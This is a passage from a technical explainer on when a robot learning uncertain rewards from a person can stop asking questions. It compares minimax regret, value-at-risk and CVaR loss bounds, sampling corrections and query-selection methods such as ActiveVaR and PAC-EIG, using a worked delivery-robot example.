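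Listing every nondominated policy quickly becomes impractical as reward parameters are added. In the 2010 tests on problems with 64 states, the average number of these policies grew from 2 with two reward parameters to about 6,100 with eight, and the time needed to find them grew from about a second to 22 hours. A partial list can still approximate minimax regret closely. With 256 states and six reward parameters, the first 500 policies brought the relative error below 2%.

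*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) applies this to a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, and calls a caregiver if the prompts fail. The caregiver has to supply 12 unknown rewards, such as the penalty for an intrusive prompt. The paper's pseudocode compares the computed regret directly with the threshold, which is unsafe when the list is incomplete. In the experiment, however, Regan and Boutilier add the error to the computed regret before comparing it with the threshold.

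With a fixed list of fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies, the bound stalled at about 18% of its starting value after roughly 40 questions. A second version updated the list during the ten seconds or so that the caregiver took to answer, dropping policies that the answers had ruled out and adding new ones. It brought the bound down to 20% of its starting value after about 12 questions, compared with almost 35 for the fixed list, and found the optimal policy after about 60. So when a bound stops falling, more computing time may help, and further questions may only waste the caregiver's time.

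### How many questions it takes

The method uses the same calculation to choose its questions. The 2011 version multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the current minimax-regret policy collects that reward, then asks about the midpoint of the range with the largest product. So a muddy corner that the policy never crosses scores zero, even if the robot knows little about it.

This is how the method in the earlier comparison could prove its policy optimal with about two thirds of the reward uncertainty remaining. It needed fewer than two yes-or-no answers per reward on average across that experiment's 20 random problems. The dementia task took about five, so the number of answers needed depends a lot on the problem.

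Regan and Boutilier also tried a task with 900 reward parameters, in which a controller allocates computing resources and the value of each allocation is hard to work out. They used the relaxed computation for this task, so the regret figures are lower bounds and are weaker evidence for a stopping rule than the results on the small problems.

### Unlikely rewards and wrong answers

Minimax regret treats every feasible reward function alike, however improbable it is. If the owner sets the top of the range for w at 200 to be safe, the short route's maximum regret rises from 14 to 194, and a robot that can mix routes takes the short one on only 3% of deliveries. Its behaviour then depends mostly on an upper limit that nobody thought hard about.

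Asking questions partly solves this problem. An implausible reward function matters only until an answer rules it out, and the answer to "is w above 100?" rules out half the range. But with 50 unknowns, there are far too many implausible combinations to rule out one by one. Wilde and colleagues instead multiply the regret between two candidate reward functions by the posterior probability of each. This directs questions towards plausible mistakes, but the result is no longer a loss, so the owner can't compare it with her limit. For example, if each candidate has a probability of 1%, a regret of 14 becomes 0.0014.

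Another option is to limit which rewards the worst case can include. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers only rewards within a fixed distance of a learned one, but someone has to choose that distance. Brown and colleagues' probabilistic bound excludes the least likely losses, which is probably the better remedy for most uses.

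Wrong answers are a more serious problem. Suppose w is really 1, but the owner misreads the first question and says that it is above 10. The range becomes 10 to 20, where the long route is always best, so the bound drops to 0 and the robot stops asking. It will lose 5 on every delivery, with no further questions to correct the mistake. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

One repair is to allow for slightly wrong answers. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, assume that a person who says they prefer one outcome may value it slightly less than the other, but by no more than a fixed margin. With a margin of 1 in the yard, "no, w is not above 10" would rule out only values above 11. This protects against small errors but not against misreading a question, and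 it limits how low the bound can go. If the true w is 5.8 and the owner answers every question correctly, the robot can never narrow the range further than 4.8 to 6.8. The better single route could still lose 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.5 the robot would never stop asking.

Vayanos and colleagues require the errors, taken together, to lie within a bounded region. This excludes unlikely combinations of errors, so the result is less conservative than it would be with only a cap on the number of inconsistent answers.

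The practical effect of noise depends on how much noise the bound allows for. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) tests a loss bound that allows a 10% chance of failure. At noise levels of 0.3 or lower, at most 3.5% of the simulated runs that stopped on the bound had a loss above the threshold. At a noise level of 0.5, between 7.6% and 9.5% did, and the margins of error extended above 10%.

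### A bound for one set of choices

Zilberstein and colleagues have two further reservations about minimax regret. It gives a guarantee once the questioning ends, but it doesn't limit in advance how many questions will be needed. A regret bound for one set of policies also doesn't generally hold for another, which matters in their application because the available ways of allocating donor hearts change with medical practice and the supply of organs. They therefore try to learn each person's weights accurately enough to reuse them, which took about 40 questions per participant.

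Suppose a builder opens the third route through the yard only after the robot has finished its six questions. The bound of 0 on the short route was correct before the third route opened, but is now wrong by about 1.5. The range for w is still valid, and the third route is best throughout it, so the robot can recalculate and switch without asking anything. But if a robot had stopped asking with two thirds of its reward uncertainty remaining, and the new route crossed the muddy corner, the owner would have to answer the questions the robot had skipped.

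## Limiting the loss at a chosen probability

An owner who can accept a small risk doesn't have to guard against every reward function still possible. She could instead set a loss limit that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The robot needs the reward posterior to apply this limit.

Brown and Niekum take their measure from finance. The value at risk at risk level α, or α-VaR, is the smallest number v for which

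P(loss ≤ v) ≥ α

where P is the probability under the reward posterior. If a policy's 0.95-VaR is 2 steps, there is at least a 95% chance that it loses no more than 2 steps. Trinh and colleagues have the robot stop once the α-VaR of its policy is no higher than ε. Values of α from 0.9 upwards are common in finance, and Brown and Niekum would choose α according to how catastrophic a failure could be and how much risk the user will accept.

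### What the quantile leaves out

After the first answer in the yard, w lies between 0 and 10. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 5% chance that w is above 9.5. The short route loses w − 6 steps when w is above 6, so its 0.95-VaR is 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 steps.

The largest possible loss is 4. Another common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at this level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Those losses are spread evenly from 3.5 to 4, so the CVaR is 3.75. The table shows how each measure of the short route's loss changes with the posterior.

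| Measure | w spread evenly from 0 to 10 | Highest 5% of values moved to 200 | One-in-a-million chance that w is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.8 | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.95-VaR | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 3.75 | 194 | 3.75 |
| Maximum | 4 | 194 | 194 |

Moving the highest 5% of values to 200 leaves the VaR at 3.5, although the robot now has a 5% chance of losing 194. With a threshold of 3.5, the robot would stop asking both before and after this change. The maximum loss ignores probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a large loss raises it as much as a 5% chance does. CVaR reflects both the size and the probability of large losses. But it is an average over the tail, so it doesn't show whether the tail consists of many moderate losses or a few enormous ones.

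CVaR is never lower than VaR, so a limit on CVaR is at least as strict as the same limit on VaR. CVaR is harder to bound from a sample, because a rare loss missing from the sample could be large enough to change the average by any amount. Brown and Niekum chose VaR partly because it is easy to compute from samples, and they name CVaR as a possible replacement. VaR is good enough if the owner could tolerate the largest possible loss, but otherwise CVaR is safer.

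Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose a policy using CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of cases. This improves the bad cases but lowers the average return. Because they apply CVaR to the return rather than the loss, using it to decide when to stop would have the same weakness as using maximin's guaranteed return.

VaR can also rise after a correct answer. After the second answer in the yard, w is between 5 and 10, and the long route has a 0.95-VaR of 0.75. The third answer narrows the range to 5–7.5 and raises the VaR to 0.875, because it rules out only values at which the long route was right. The values at which that route is wrong now make up 40% of the range instead of 20%. The maximum loss is 1 both times. With a threshold of 0.8, a robot using VaR would stop after two answers, while one that used the maximum and had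 to choose a single route would need four.

### From sampled rewards to a bound

Brown and Niekum estimate the quantile from a sample:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Compute the policy's loss under each one.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Use the k-th smallest loss as the bound.

The index k has to be higher than the obvious choice, αN, which is 950 for α = 0.95 and 1,000 samples. Because samples vary, the 950th loss falls below the true VaR slightly more than half the time, and a robot that relied on it would often stop too early.

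To find out how much higher, let v be the true α-VaR. Each sampled loss has a probability of at most α of falling below v. The k-th smallest loss is too low only if at least k of the N losses fall below v. So if the samples are independent, the probability that the bound is high enough is at least

Σ C(N, i)·α^i·(1 − α)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to k − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. This is the probability of at most k − 1 heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The robot uses the smallest k for which the sum reaches the required estimation confidence, for example 95%.

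Estimation confidence and the risk level are easy to confuse because both are often 0.95. The owner chooses the risk level, which concerns her true reward function. Estimation confidence concerns only how well the sample represents the posterior, so the robot can raise it by computing for longer, without asking her anything.

If the robot uses the largest of its N losses as the bound, the formula for estimation confidence reduces to 1 − α^N. This first reaches 95% at 59 samples for α = 0.95, and at 299 for α = 0.99. With fewer samples, even the largest loss doesn't give 95% confidence. Brown and Niekum's published formula doesn't flag this. With 40 samples and α = 0.95, it returns the largest loss, which has an estimation confidence of only 87%.

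More samples also make the bound tighter. In the yard after the first answer, where the true VaR is 3.5, the bound would average about 3.8 with 59 samples and 3.6 with 1,000.

### Which value to take

Brown and Niekum replace the binomial sum with a normal approximation. With 1,000 samples, α = 0.95 and 95% estimation confidence, it gives

k = ⌈950 + 1.645·√(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) − 0.5⌉ = 961

where the brackets mean rounding up. The exact sum gives 94.0% for the 961st loss and 95.7% for the 962nd, so the approximation is one place too low. With this many samples, the error hardly matters.

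Trinh and colleagues use the exact binomial distribution and correctly set the probability equal to that of at most k − 1 heads. But they then take k from the inverse of the distribution, which gives the number of heads, k − 1, so the index in their printed rule is one lower than their equation requires. With 1,000 samples, the rule also gives 961 instead of 962. With 59 samples, it picks the 58th loss instead of the 59th, and the estimation confidence drops from 95% to about 80%. Adding one to the index corrects the rule.

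A bigger problem is that the samples are usually not independent. Both papers use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that moves through the possible reward functions in small random steps and visits each region roughly in proportion to its probability. Because the steps are small, neighbouring samples are similar. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps in their grid worlds, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which left about 495 samples.

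Suppose a robot skips this thinning, and its chain moves to a new, independent reward function only once every 20 steps. Its 1,000 samples then contain only 50 different losses, each repeated 20 times. The 961st smallest loss is the 49th smallest of those 50, which gives an estimation confidence of 72%. Even the largest loss would give only 92%. The formula should therefore use the effective sample size, which is the number of independent samples that would carry as much information.

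Trinh and colleagues point to proofs that the sampling converges quickly, but those proofs don't measure how similar the samples from a particular run are. A chain can also spend the whole run in one region and miss another where the policy would do badly, and then the bound looks precise but is wrong. An easy way to look for this problem is to start several chains from different reward functions and compare their losses.

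### How tight the bound was in tests

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random worlds of 9 by 9 squares. Each square had one of eight terrains, and the robot had to learn their rewards from demonstrations. Its moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. They knew the true reward functions, so they could check how often the bound was at least as high as the true loss and how far it was above that loss.

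For comparison, they derived a bound that needs no posterior. It uses feature counts, the discounted amount of time a policy spends on each terrain. If μ\* is the vector of the demonstrator's feature counts and μ is the vector for the robot's policy, the loss under reward weights w is w·(μ\* − μ). When the absolute weights add up to 1, the loss is largest if all the weight falls on the terrain where the two counts differ most, so the feature-count bound is the size of that difference. The bound was never too low in the main test, but it was much looser than the VaR bounds because it may correspond to a reward function that is very unlikely given the demonstrations. It also assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally, and estimating her feature counts accurately may take many demonstrations.

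The feature-count bound can be misleading, as a test on a simulated motorway shows. The robot received one 100-step demonstration in which the driver avoided every collision and changed lanes at random. It then had to rank three ready-made policies.

| Policy | Average collisions | Feature-count bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
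| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the only safe policy last because that policy spends more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. Collisions take up fewer steps than lane-keeping, so they have less effect on the counts. The posterior gives little probability to reward functions that depend on lanes but not collisions, so the VaR bound ranks the policies correctly.

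Brown and Niekum also compared their bound with one that Syed and Schapire published in 2008. The 2008 bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random observations is likely to be from its true value. The table gives average bounds over the 200 grid worlds.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share not too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
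| 0.95-VaR | 0.9372 | 0.2532 | 0.1328 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.1428 | 0.2937 | 0.1535 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-type | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

According to the paper, the Hoeffding-type bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.9372 that the VaR bound reaches with one. The published figures seem to use a discount factor of 0.95 and a permitted failure chance of 0.95, instead of the stated 0.9 and 0.05. With the stated settings, the formula gives a bound of 101.9 after one demonstration and requires about 11,800 demonstrations to match 0.9372. The conclusion is the same under both sets of settings. No policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, so a bound of 47 or 142 is uninformative.

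The Hoeffding-type bound needs no prior and holds whatever the true reward function is. The VaR bound is tighter because it assumes a prior and a model of how people choose. Both assumptions suited the main grid-world test, where the true rewards were drawn at random from the same kind of distribution as the prior, the demonstrations were perfect, and β was set high to match. The 98% is therefore good evidence that the calculation works when the model is right. A later section covers what happens when β is wrong.

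The result also depends on the policy being judged. In a further test, Brown and Niekum changed the optimal policy's action in up to 64 of the 81 states. With nine demonstrations, the VaR bounds were still high enough in more than 95% of the worlds. With only one demonstration, the bounds became less accurate as the policy got worse, except for the 0.99-VaR bound, so a higher risk level seems wise when the robot has seen very few demonstrations.

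### One quantile for each state

Brown and colleagues limit the VaR of each starting state separately. At α = 0.95, each state then has at most a 5% chance of a loss above the threshold, but the chance that all the states' losses are within the threshold can be lower than 95%. With ten states whose losses are independent, it can be as low as 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

Losses in different states are rarely independent, because they depend on the same reward weights. If all ten routes cross the same wet patch, a high w makes them all bad together, and the joint probability may still be 95%. Without knowing how the losses are related, the owner can be sure only that the joint probability is at least 50%, because the ten 5% risks might never overlap and would then add up to 50%.

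One remedy is to divide the permitted failure chance among the states, giving each of the ten 0.5% instead of 5%. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for single actions. They define the immediate regret in a state as the return the robot loses by taking its policy's action once and behaving optimally afterwards. If a policy's overall loss has more than a 1 − α chance of reaching ε, then in at least one of the |S| states the immediate regret has at least a (1 − α)/|S| chance of reaching (1 − γ)ε. So a robot that rules this out in every state has shown that its whole policy is safe enough.

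On a grid with 64 states and α = 0.95, the permitted chance per state is only about 0.08%. Even if the robot used the largest sampled value in each state, it would need more than 3,800 independent samples for 95% estimation confidence in a single state. With γ at 0.9, each action could also lose at most a tenth of ε.

A simpler solution works for starting states. For each sampled reward function, the robot finds the largest loss among all the starting states it checks. It then sorts these largest losses and takes one quantile, as before. The resulting bound covers all those states together and accounts for how their losses are related, without anyone having to work that out. The robot has already computed the losses it needs, so this adds almost no computation.

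### Stopping on a posterior that keeps changing

A robot that checks its bound after every answer stops the first time the bound is low enough. In classical statistics, this optional stopping is a well-known cause of false positives. A correct posterior is much less vulnerable, because it depends on the answers the owner has given, and the robot's reason for stopping after those answers adds no information about her reward function.

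*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) calls this property calibration. Of the statements to which a correct model gives a probability of 95%, 95% are true, whatever rule decides when to stop. But this is an average over true values drawn from the prior, and the paper notes that, ideally, it would also hold for a range of fixed true values.

The yard example shows what the average can hide. Suppose w is either 5 or 7, with a 90% prior probability of 5. The wrong route then loses 1 in either case. The robot keeps asking the owner which route she prefers until it is at least 95% sure which route is right. Each answer has an independent 80% chance of being right, and the robot knows this.

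After a single answer in favour of the short route, the probability that w = 5 is 97%, so the robot stops. To settle on the long route, it needs four more answers for the long route than for the short one. Averaged over the prior, the robot chooses the wrong route 2.8% of the time, which is within the permitted 5%. The error rate is 0.3% for an owner whose w is 5 and 25% for one whose w is 7.

The calculation is correct, but owners with w = 7 are rare under the prior, so their failures hardly affect the average. If the robot started from even odds, it would need a lead of three answers for either route and would be wrong 1.5% of the time for each kind of owner. A uniform prior does not always solve this, because it can be uniform over reward weights and still strongly favour one policy.

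De Heide and Grünwald (2017) show in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that calibration can fail under optional stopping when the true value is fixed rather than drawn from the prior. They discuss a simulation by Jeffrey Rouder, who did draw the true values from the prior. Each simulated experiment continued until the odds reached ten to one for either hypothesis, or until it had 25 observations, and the odds remained calibrated. In their view, only someone whose prior adequately represents her beliefs can say that optional stopping is no problem for her. Most people choose priors for convenience. Brown and Niekum, for example, use a uniform prior throughout and leave the effects of other priors to future work.

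So what "95%" means for an owner depends on whose rewards the prior describes. If the prior comes from data on many similar owners, the figure is a reasonable forecast for the group, but an owner with unusual preferences may face a much higher risk.

### Why sampling errors add up

Repeated checks cause a separate problem, even if the prior is perfect. Each bound comes from a finite sample, so at 95% estimation confidence it has up to a 5% chance of falling below the true VaR. A robot that stops the first time the bound is below the threshold risks stopping wrongly at every check. If the true VaR stays just above the threshold for 20 checks, and the robot draws fresh samples each time, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A false pass is much less likely while the true VaR is far above the threshold.

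Dividing the permitted sampling error by the number of checks solves the problem. With 20 checks and a total permitted error of 5%, each check is allowed 0.25%, and the minimum number of samples rises from 59 to 117. With 1,000 samples, the robot takes the 969th loss instead of the 962nd. In the yard, after the first answer, this would raise the bound by less than a tenth of a step. The correction takes the owner almost no extra time, so there is little reason to leave it out.

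*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) works out such a scheme in full. Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or money, such as the training options of a machine-learning system. It fits a probabilistic model to the results and uses it to choose the next test. Regret is the gap between the best possible result and the result of the chosen setting. The search stops when the model gives a high enough probability that the regret is at most ε, which is equivalent to limiting the VaR of the regret to ε at that probability level.

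Wilson splits the total permitted chance of failure in two. If the user permits 5%, for instance, 2.5% can go to the risk that the regret exceeds ε even though the model's probability really is high enough, and 2.5% to sampling errors over the whole search. The model's probability must then reach 97.5% before the search stops. If a robot instead uses α = 0.95 and permits a further 5% for sampling errors over all its checks, the overall guarantee is only 90%.

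The allowance for sampling errors is then shared among the checks. If the search has a maximum length, each check can get an equal share. Otherwise Wilson recommends checking at increasingly long intervals, with smaller and smaller shares that never add up to more than the total. A single check works like this:

1. Draw 64 possible functions from the model and count how many put the current setting within ε of their best value.
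2. Calculate a confidence interval for the true proportion.
3. If the whole interval lies above or below 97.5%, accept that verdict.
4. Otherwise increase the sample by half and try again, using part of the check's remaining allowance.

Early in a search the proportion might be 40%, and 64 draws are plenty to show that this is too low. The algorithm uses a lot of computing time only when the decision is close.

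Wilson proves that, if the model is correct, the search eventually stops and the overall chance of failure stays within the limit. In tests with a correct model and a target of 95%, between 96% and 100% of searches succeeded. For practical reasons, Wilson capped each check at 1,000 draws and used the estimate even if the interval still contained 97.5%, so the guarantee wasn't always enforced in these experiments.

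Most of the tests again went into confirming that a setting already found was good enough. In one set of six-dimensional problems, the typical search found such a setting after 40 tests but stopped only after 134.

### A bound that holds at every check

Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, calculate an upper bound on the regret from a formula, without sampling, and stop the search when the bound falls to ε. With the chosen probability, the bound holds at all steps simultaneously, so the user can check it as often as she likes. They ensure this by giving step t a share of the permitted error proportional to 1/t², which keeps the total finite however long the search lasts. In their numerical examples, the new bound is at least 30% lower than the standard one for the same search method and takes less than a millisecond to check.

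They class Wilson's rule as a heuristic because in practice it approximates both its draws and the maximum of each draw numerically. Their experiments suggest that avoiding these approximations takes many more steps. The table shows the average stopping step on problems where the model was correct, with the share of successful searches in brackets. The target was again 95%.

| Problem | First good enough setting | Wilson | Wang and colleagues | Maximum |
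|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, less noise | 6.0 | 6.4 (98%) | 76.6 (100%) | 128 |
| 2 dimensions, more noise | 6.3 | 7.4 (94%) | 115.2 (100%) | 128 |
| 6 dimensions, less noise | 9.6 | 13.9 (96%) | 483.3 (100%) | 512 |
| 6 dimensions, more noise | 11.7 | 16.2 (92%) | 509.9 (100%) | 512 |

Wilson's rule falls slightly short of the target in two rows, but each row covers only 50 searches, so 92% could easily be due to chance. The formula never fails, but it takes 12 to 35 times as many steps, and in the last row it uses almost the whole budget. That may be acceptable when each step is a simulation that takes little compute, but if each step were a question to the owner of a delivery robot, she would probably stop answering long before the search ended.

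Wang and colleagues point out that their bound becomes tighter if the user checks only at a few steps fixed in advance, because fewer checks then share the permitted error. The delivery robot could check after 5, 10, 15 and 20 answers instead of after every one. Each check would then need at least 86 samples instead of 117, but the robot might ask up to four unnecessary questions. The extra samples take only computing time, so checking after every answer is usually better.

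## Choosing the queries and the policy that bring the bound down

The delivery robot took six questions to bring its bound to zero because it always asked about the midpoint of the range left for w. One question would have been enough, because the robot knows the length of both routes and can work out that they are equally good at w = 6. It can then ask "is w above 6?", and either answer determines which route to take.

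Questioning ends when the bound reaches the threshold, so the robot should ask whatever lowers the bound fastest.

Few real problems have a single unknown and a break-even point that can be worked out by hand, so a common approach is to estimate the possible error in each part of the task and find where it matters most. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) uses one error estimate both to choose queries and to decide when to stop. The learner doesn't know how its environment works, so it has to explore as well as query the expert. In each round it plans a path towards states where its remaining error could matter, observes what happens and what the expert recommends there, and updates the estimate. It stops when the estimated error is at most a quarter of ε. The learner spends little time on states that are hard to reach, because an error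 there hardly affects the result.

### ActiveVaR, step by step

Brown and colleagues apply the same idea to value at risk. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, starts with some demonstrations, a risk level α and a threshold ε, and works like this:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
2. Take the most probable reward function (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) and compute the best policy for it.
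3. Calculate the α-VaR of that policy's loss from each possible starting state, and pick the state where it is highest.
4. Ask the person which action to take in that state, and add the answer to the demonstrations.
5. Draw a new sample, and update the most probable reward function and its policy.
6. Stop if the highest α-VaR over all starting states is now below ε. Otherwise go back to step 3.

Steps 3 and 6 use the same numbers, so the stopping test needs almost no extra computation. But because the test comes after the question, the robot always asks at least once, even if the first demonstrations were enough. Running the test before step 4 as well would fix this.

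In a second version, the robot asks for a critique. It follows its current policy from the worst state for a fixed number of steps, and the person marks the good and bad parts of the trajectory. She only has to recognise good behaviour, which is often easier than naming the right action for an isolated situation.

A small grid world with coloured squares shows how ActiveVaR differs from an older method, which queries the state where the person's action is most uncertain. Both methods start with the same demonstration and choose the same first query, about a state next to a blue square. The older method then queries another state next to blue. ActiveVaR queries a state next to yellow, because every path from the right-hand side of the grid has to cross blue, so learning more about blue would not change what the robot does there.

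### What ActiveVaR saved in tests

Brown and colleagues tested both versions on grids of 8 by 8 squares with 48 random features. With action queries, ActiveVaR lowered the policy loss faster than the older method. With critiques, they compared ActiveVaR with ARC, Cui and Niekum's method, which chooses the trajectory expected to give the most information about the reward function. ARC learned more from each critique, but one round took 865.7 seconds, compared with 0.0101 seconds for ActiveVaR.

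These timings probably leave out posterior sampling, since choosing a trajectory at random took 0.0015 seconds, which is hardly long enough to draw a sample. In similar grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues needed between 5 seconds and 5 minutes of sampling after each answer, and choosing the next question took negligible time by comparison. So a person using ActiveVaR may still have to wait, but ARC would add another quarter of an hour per question. ARC makes sense if the person's time is very expensive and the robot can compute overnight.

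ActiveVaR was only slightly better than random critiques on these grids. Brown and colleagues think this is because nearly every state was informative when all 48 features mattered. When they tested a world with sparse features and rewards, where few states were informative, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst actual loss below 0.01. Choosing queries carefully therefore matters most when dangerous situations are rare, which is also when a person is least likely to demonstrate them unprompted. In a driving simulator, ActiveVaR's queries shifted towards unusual traffic situations as the number of initial demonstrations grew.

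In the table-setting experiment, the robot learned to put a vase in the centre of a table with four other objects, and a spoon in a bowl among six distractors. Before each question, it generated 50 random arrangements and asked about the one where the 0.95-VaR of its placement error was highest. Over 100 simulated trials, this led to smaller errors than asking about random arrangements. The bound stayed above the actual worst error and came closer to it with each demonstration. These results are averages, so they don't show how often the bound was too low in individual trials, which is what matters to someone with one robot.

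### Asking about the regret of each action

Bajgar and colleagues choose queries by how much the answer should reveal about the robot's mistakes. Their method, PAC-EIG, takes its name from "probably approximately correct", meaning a loss below ε with high probability, and "expected information gain". It uses the immediate regret introduced earlier, the loss from a single action. For each sampled reward function, it compares the policy's action in each state with every alternative and puts the result in one of three classes:

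- correct, if the alternative is no better;
- approximately correct, if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε;
- not correct, if it is better by (1 − γ)ε or more.

The method then estimates how much a demonstration from each starting state would reduce the uncertainty about these classes, averaged over the demonstrations the person might give. Because the middle class separates the other two, a person whose best action clearly differs from the robot's will behave noticeably differently from one who agrees with the robot, so her demonstration is sure to be informative. Bajgar and colleagues use this to prove that the method reaches the required loss limit within a bounded expected number of queries.

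Choosing queries to reduce uncertainty about the total regret would work poorly. Suppose the robot knows that one action returns 0 and that, of two others, one returns 50 and the other −100, but not which is which. If it plays safe and takes the 0, its regret is certainly 50, so there is no uncertainty about the regret for a query to reduce. Comparing the safe action with each alternative separately does reveal uncertainty, because either alternative could be much better or much worse.

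The next table compares expected information with uncertainty about what the owner will do, which some older methods use to choose queries. Both are calculated assuming that the owner picks the better of two actions 80% of the time and that the actions differ enough to matter.

| Situation | Uncertainty about her answer | Expected information about regret |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, equally likely to be best | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
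| Two actions, best one 99% certain | 0.73 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Five actions with identical results | 2.32 bits | 0 |

A method that follows the middle column asks about the last situation first. It learns nothing from her answer, so it keeps asking the same question forever. Bajgar and colleagues demonstrated this with a "jail" square that the agent cannot leave. An action-entropy method published by Kweon and others in 2023 asked about the jail every time and learned nothing, while PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 test runs. A similar problem occurred on a grid with random rewards, where the entropy method stopped making much progress after about 50 queries because it kept asking about states where several actions were similarly good. A robot with a loss threshold would never stop in such a case, because the bound would never change.

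### Counting how often a state matters

PAC-EIG weights all states equally. A second version, νPAC-EIG, first multiplies the immediate regret in each state by ν, the expected discounted number of times the policy visits that state. The policy's total loss is exactly the sum of these products. If the robot visits a corner of the yard once in a hundred deliveries and would lose the equivalent of 5 steps there, the corner counts for 0.05 steps.

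The weights made a clear difference on grids of 10 by 10 squares with only two starting states, where much of the grid was irrelevant. By the 50th query, νPAC-EIG had a policy with no actual loss and at least a 90% posterior probability that its loss was no more than 0.1. ActiveVaR and plain PAC-EIG performed about equally, both clearly worse than νPAC-EIG. (In the journal version of the paper, Bajgar and colleagues label νPAC-EIG simply "PAC-EIG", so it is easy to confuse with the plain method.) On grids of 8 by 8 squares where the robot could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods. All the runs lasted 150 queries, so the 50th query is when a stopping rule would have ended the questioning.

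The weighted version suits an owner who has set a limit on the average loss and knows where deliveries start. It is a poor choice if her limit applies to the worst starting state, because it gives little weight to the rare cases that such a limit is meant to cover. With this version, the robot also needs a separate stopping test that computes the loss of the whole policy. In these experiments (1 − γ)ε was 0.01, so weighted regrets just below that in 100 states could add up to nearly 1, ten times the limit.

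### Asking too early on the path

ActiveVaR can ask about the wrong decision when one choice follows another. Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which a robot faces two choices in a row. At the first, one action earns 2 and the other loses 2. At the second, one earns 10 and the other loses 10. The robot doesn't know which action is which at either choice, and it may start at either one.

The loss from a wrong action is 4 at the first choice and 20 at the second. With γ at 0.9, a robot that starts at the first choice could lose 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 in all, so ActiveVaR asks about the first choice, although most of that loss comes from the second. The owner's answer reduces the average loss over the two starting points only from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas a question about the second choice would have reduced it to 1. (The paper's formula for the 10.5 is 6 + 10γ, which should be 6 + 5γ.)

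How much the order of the questions matters depends on the threshold. Asking about the first choice lowers the highest VaR from 22 to 20, while asking about the second instead lowers it to 4. With a threshold of 5, ActiveVaR therefore needs two questions, although asking only about the second choice would be enough. With a threshold of 1, the robot has to ask both questions, so the order makes no difference.

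Bajgar and colleagues suggest ranking states by their immediate regret, which would solve the problem. Asking the owner to demonstrate the whole path from the start would also solve it, and would settle both choices at once. They still consider ActiveVaR a strong option, and their experiments support this. It is simple, and it seems to lose little when the robot can start anywhere.

### Changing the policy instead of asking

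The bound depends on both the policy and what the robot knows. ActiveVaR always uses the best policy for the most probable reward function, but another policy may have a much lower bound under the same posterior.

Suppose the robot's posterior gives a 94% chance that w is 5 and a 6% chance that it is 20. The short route is best for both the most probable value of w and the average value, 5.9. But the short route's 0.95-VaR is 14, because the chance that w is 20 is above 5%. The long route's 0.95-VaR is 1. With a threshold of 1, the robot could switch to the long route and stop without asking anything, and its average loss would rise by a tenth of a step.

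| Chance that w is 20 | Route | Average loss | 0.95-VaR | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | short | 0.84 | 14 | 14 |
| 6% | long | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | short | 0.56 | 0 | 11.2 |
| 4% | long | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

Brown and Niekum tried this on a small grid of white and red squares. The robot had seen one demonstration, which suggested that red was worse than white but not how much worse. Starting from the maximum-likelihood policy, the program tried changing the action in one state at a time, kept the change that lowered the 0.99-VaR most, and repeated this until no change lowered it further. The original policy treated red as only slightly worse than white, while the final policy avoided red.

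This kind of hill climbing can get stuck. If the better route requires new actions in three states, changing only one of them may send the robot into a wall, and the program will reject the change. Finding the policy with the lowest VaR is NP-hard in general.

More seriously, using VaR to choose a policy can lead to one whose losses lie in the 5% of cases that VaR leaves out, as the last two rows of the table show. When the chance of the bad case falls to 4%, the short route's VaR is 0, so a program that minimises VaR chooses that route, even though it could still lose 14. A program that minimises CVaR chooses the long route in both situations.

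Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore use CVaR. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

λ·(average performance) + (1 − λ)·(CVaR of performance)

over the reward posterior. At λ = 1 the robot simply uses the average reward function, and at λ = 0 it considers only the bad cases. The problem can be written as a linear program over visit frequencies, so an ordinary laptop solves it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

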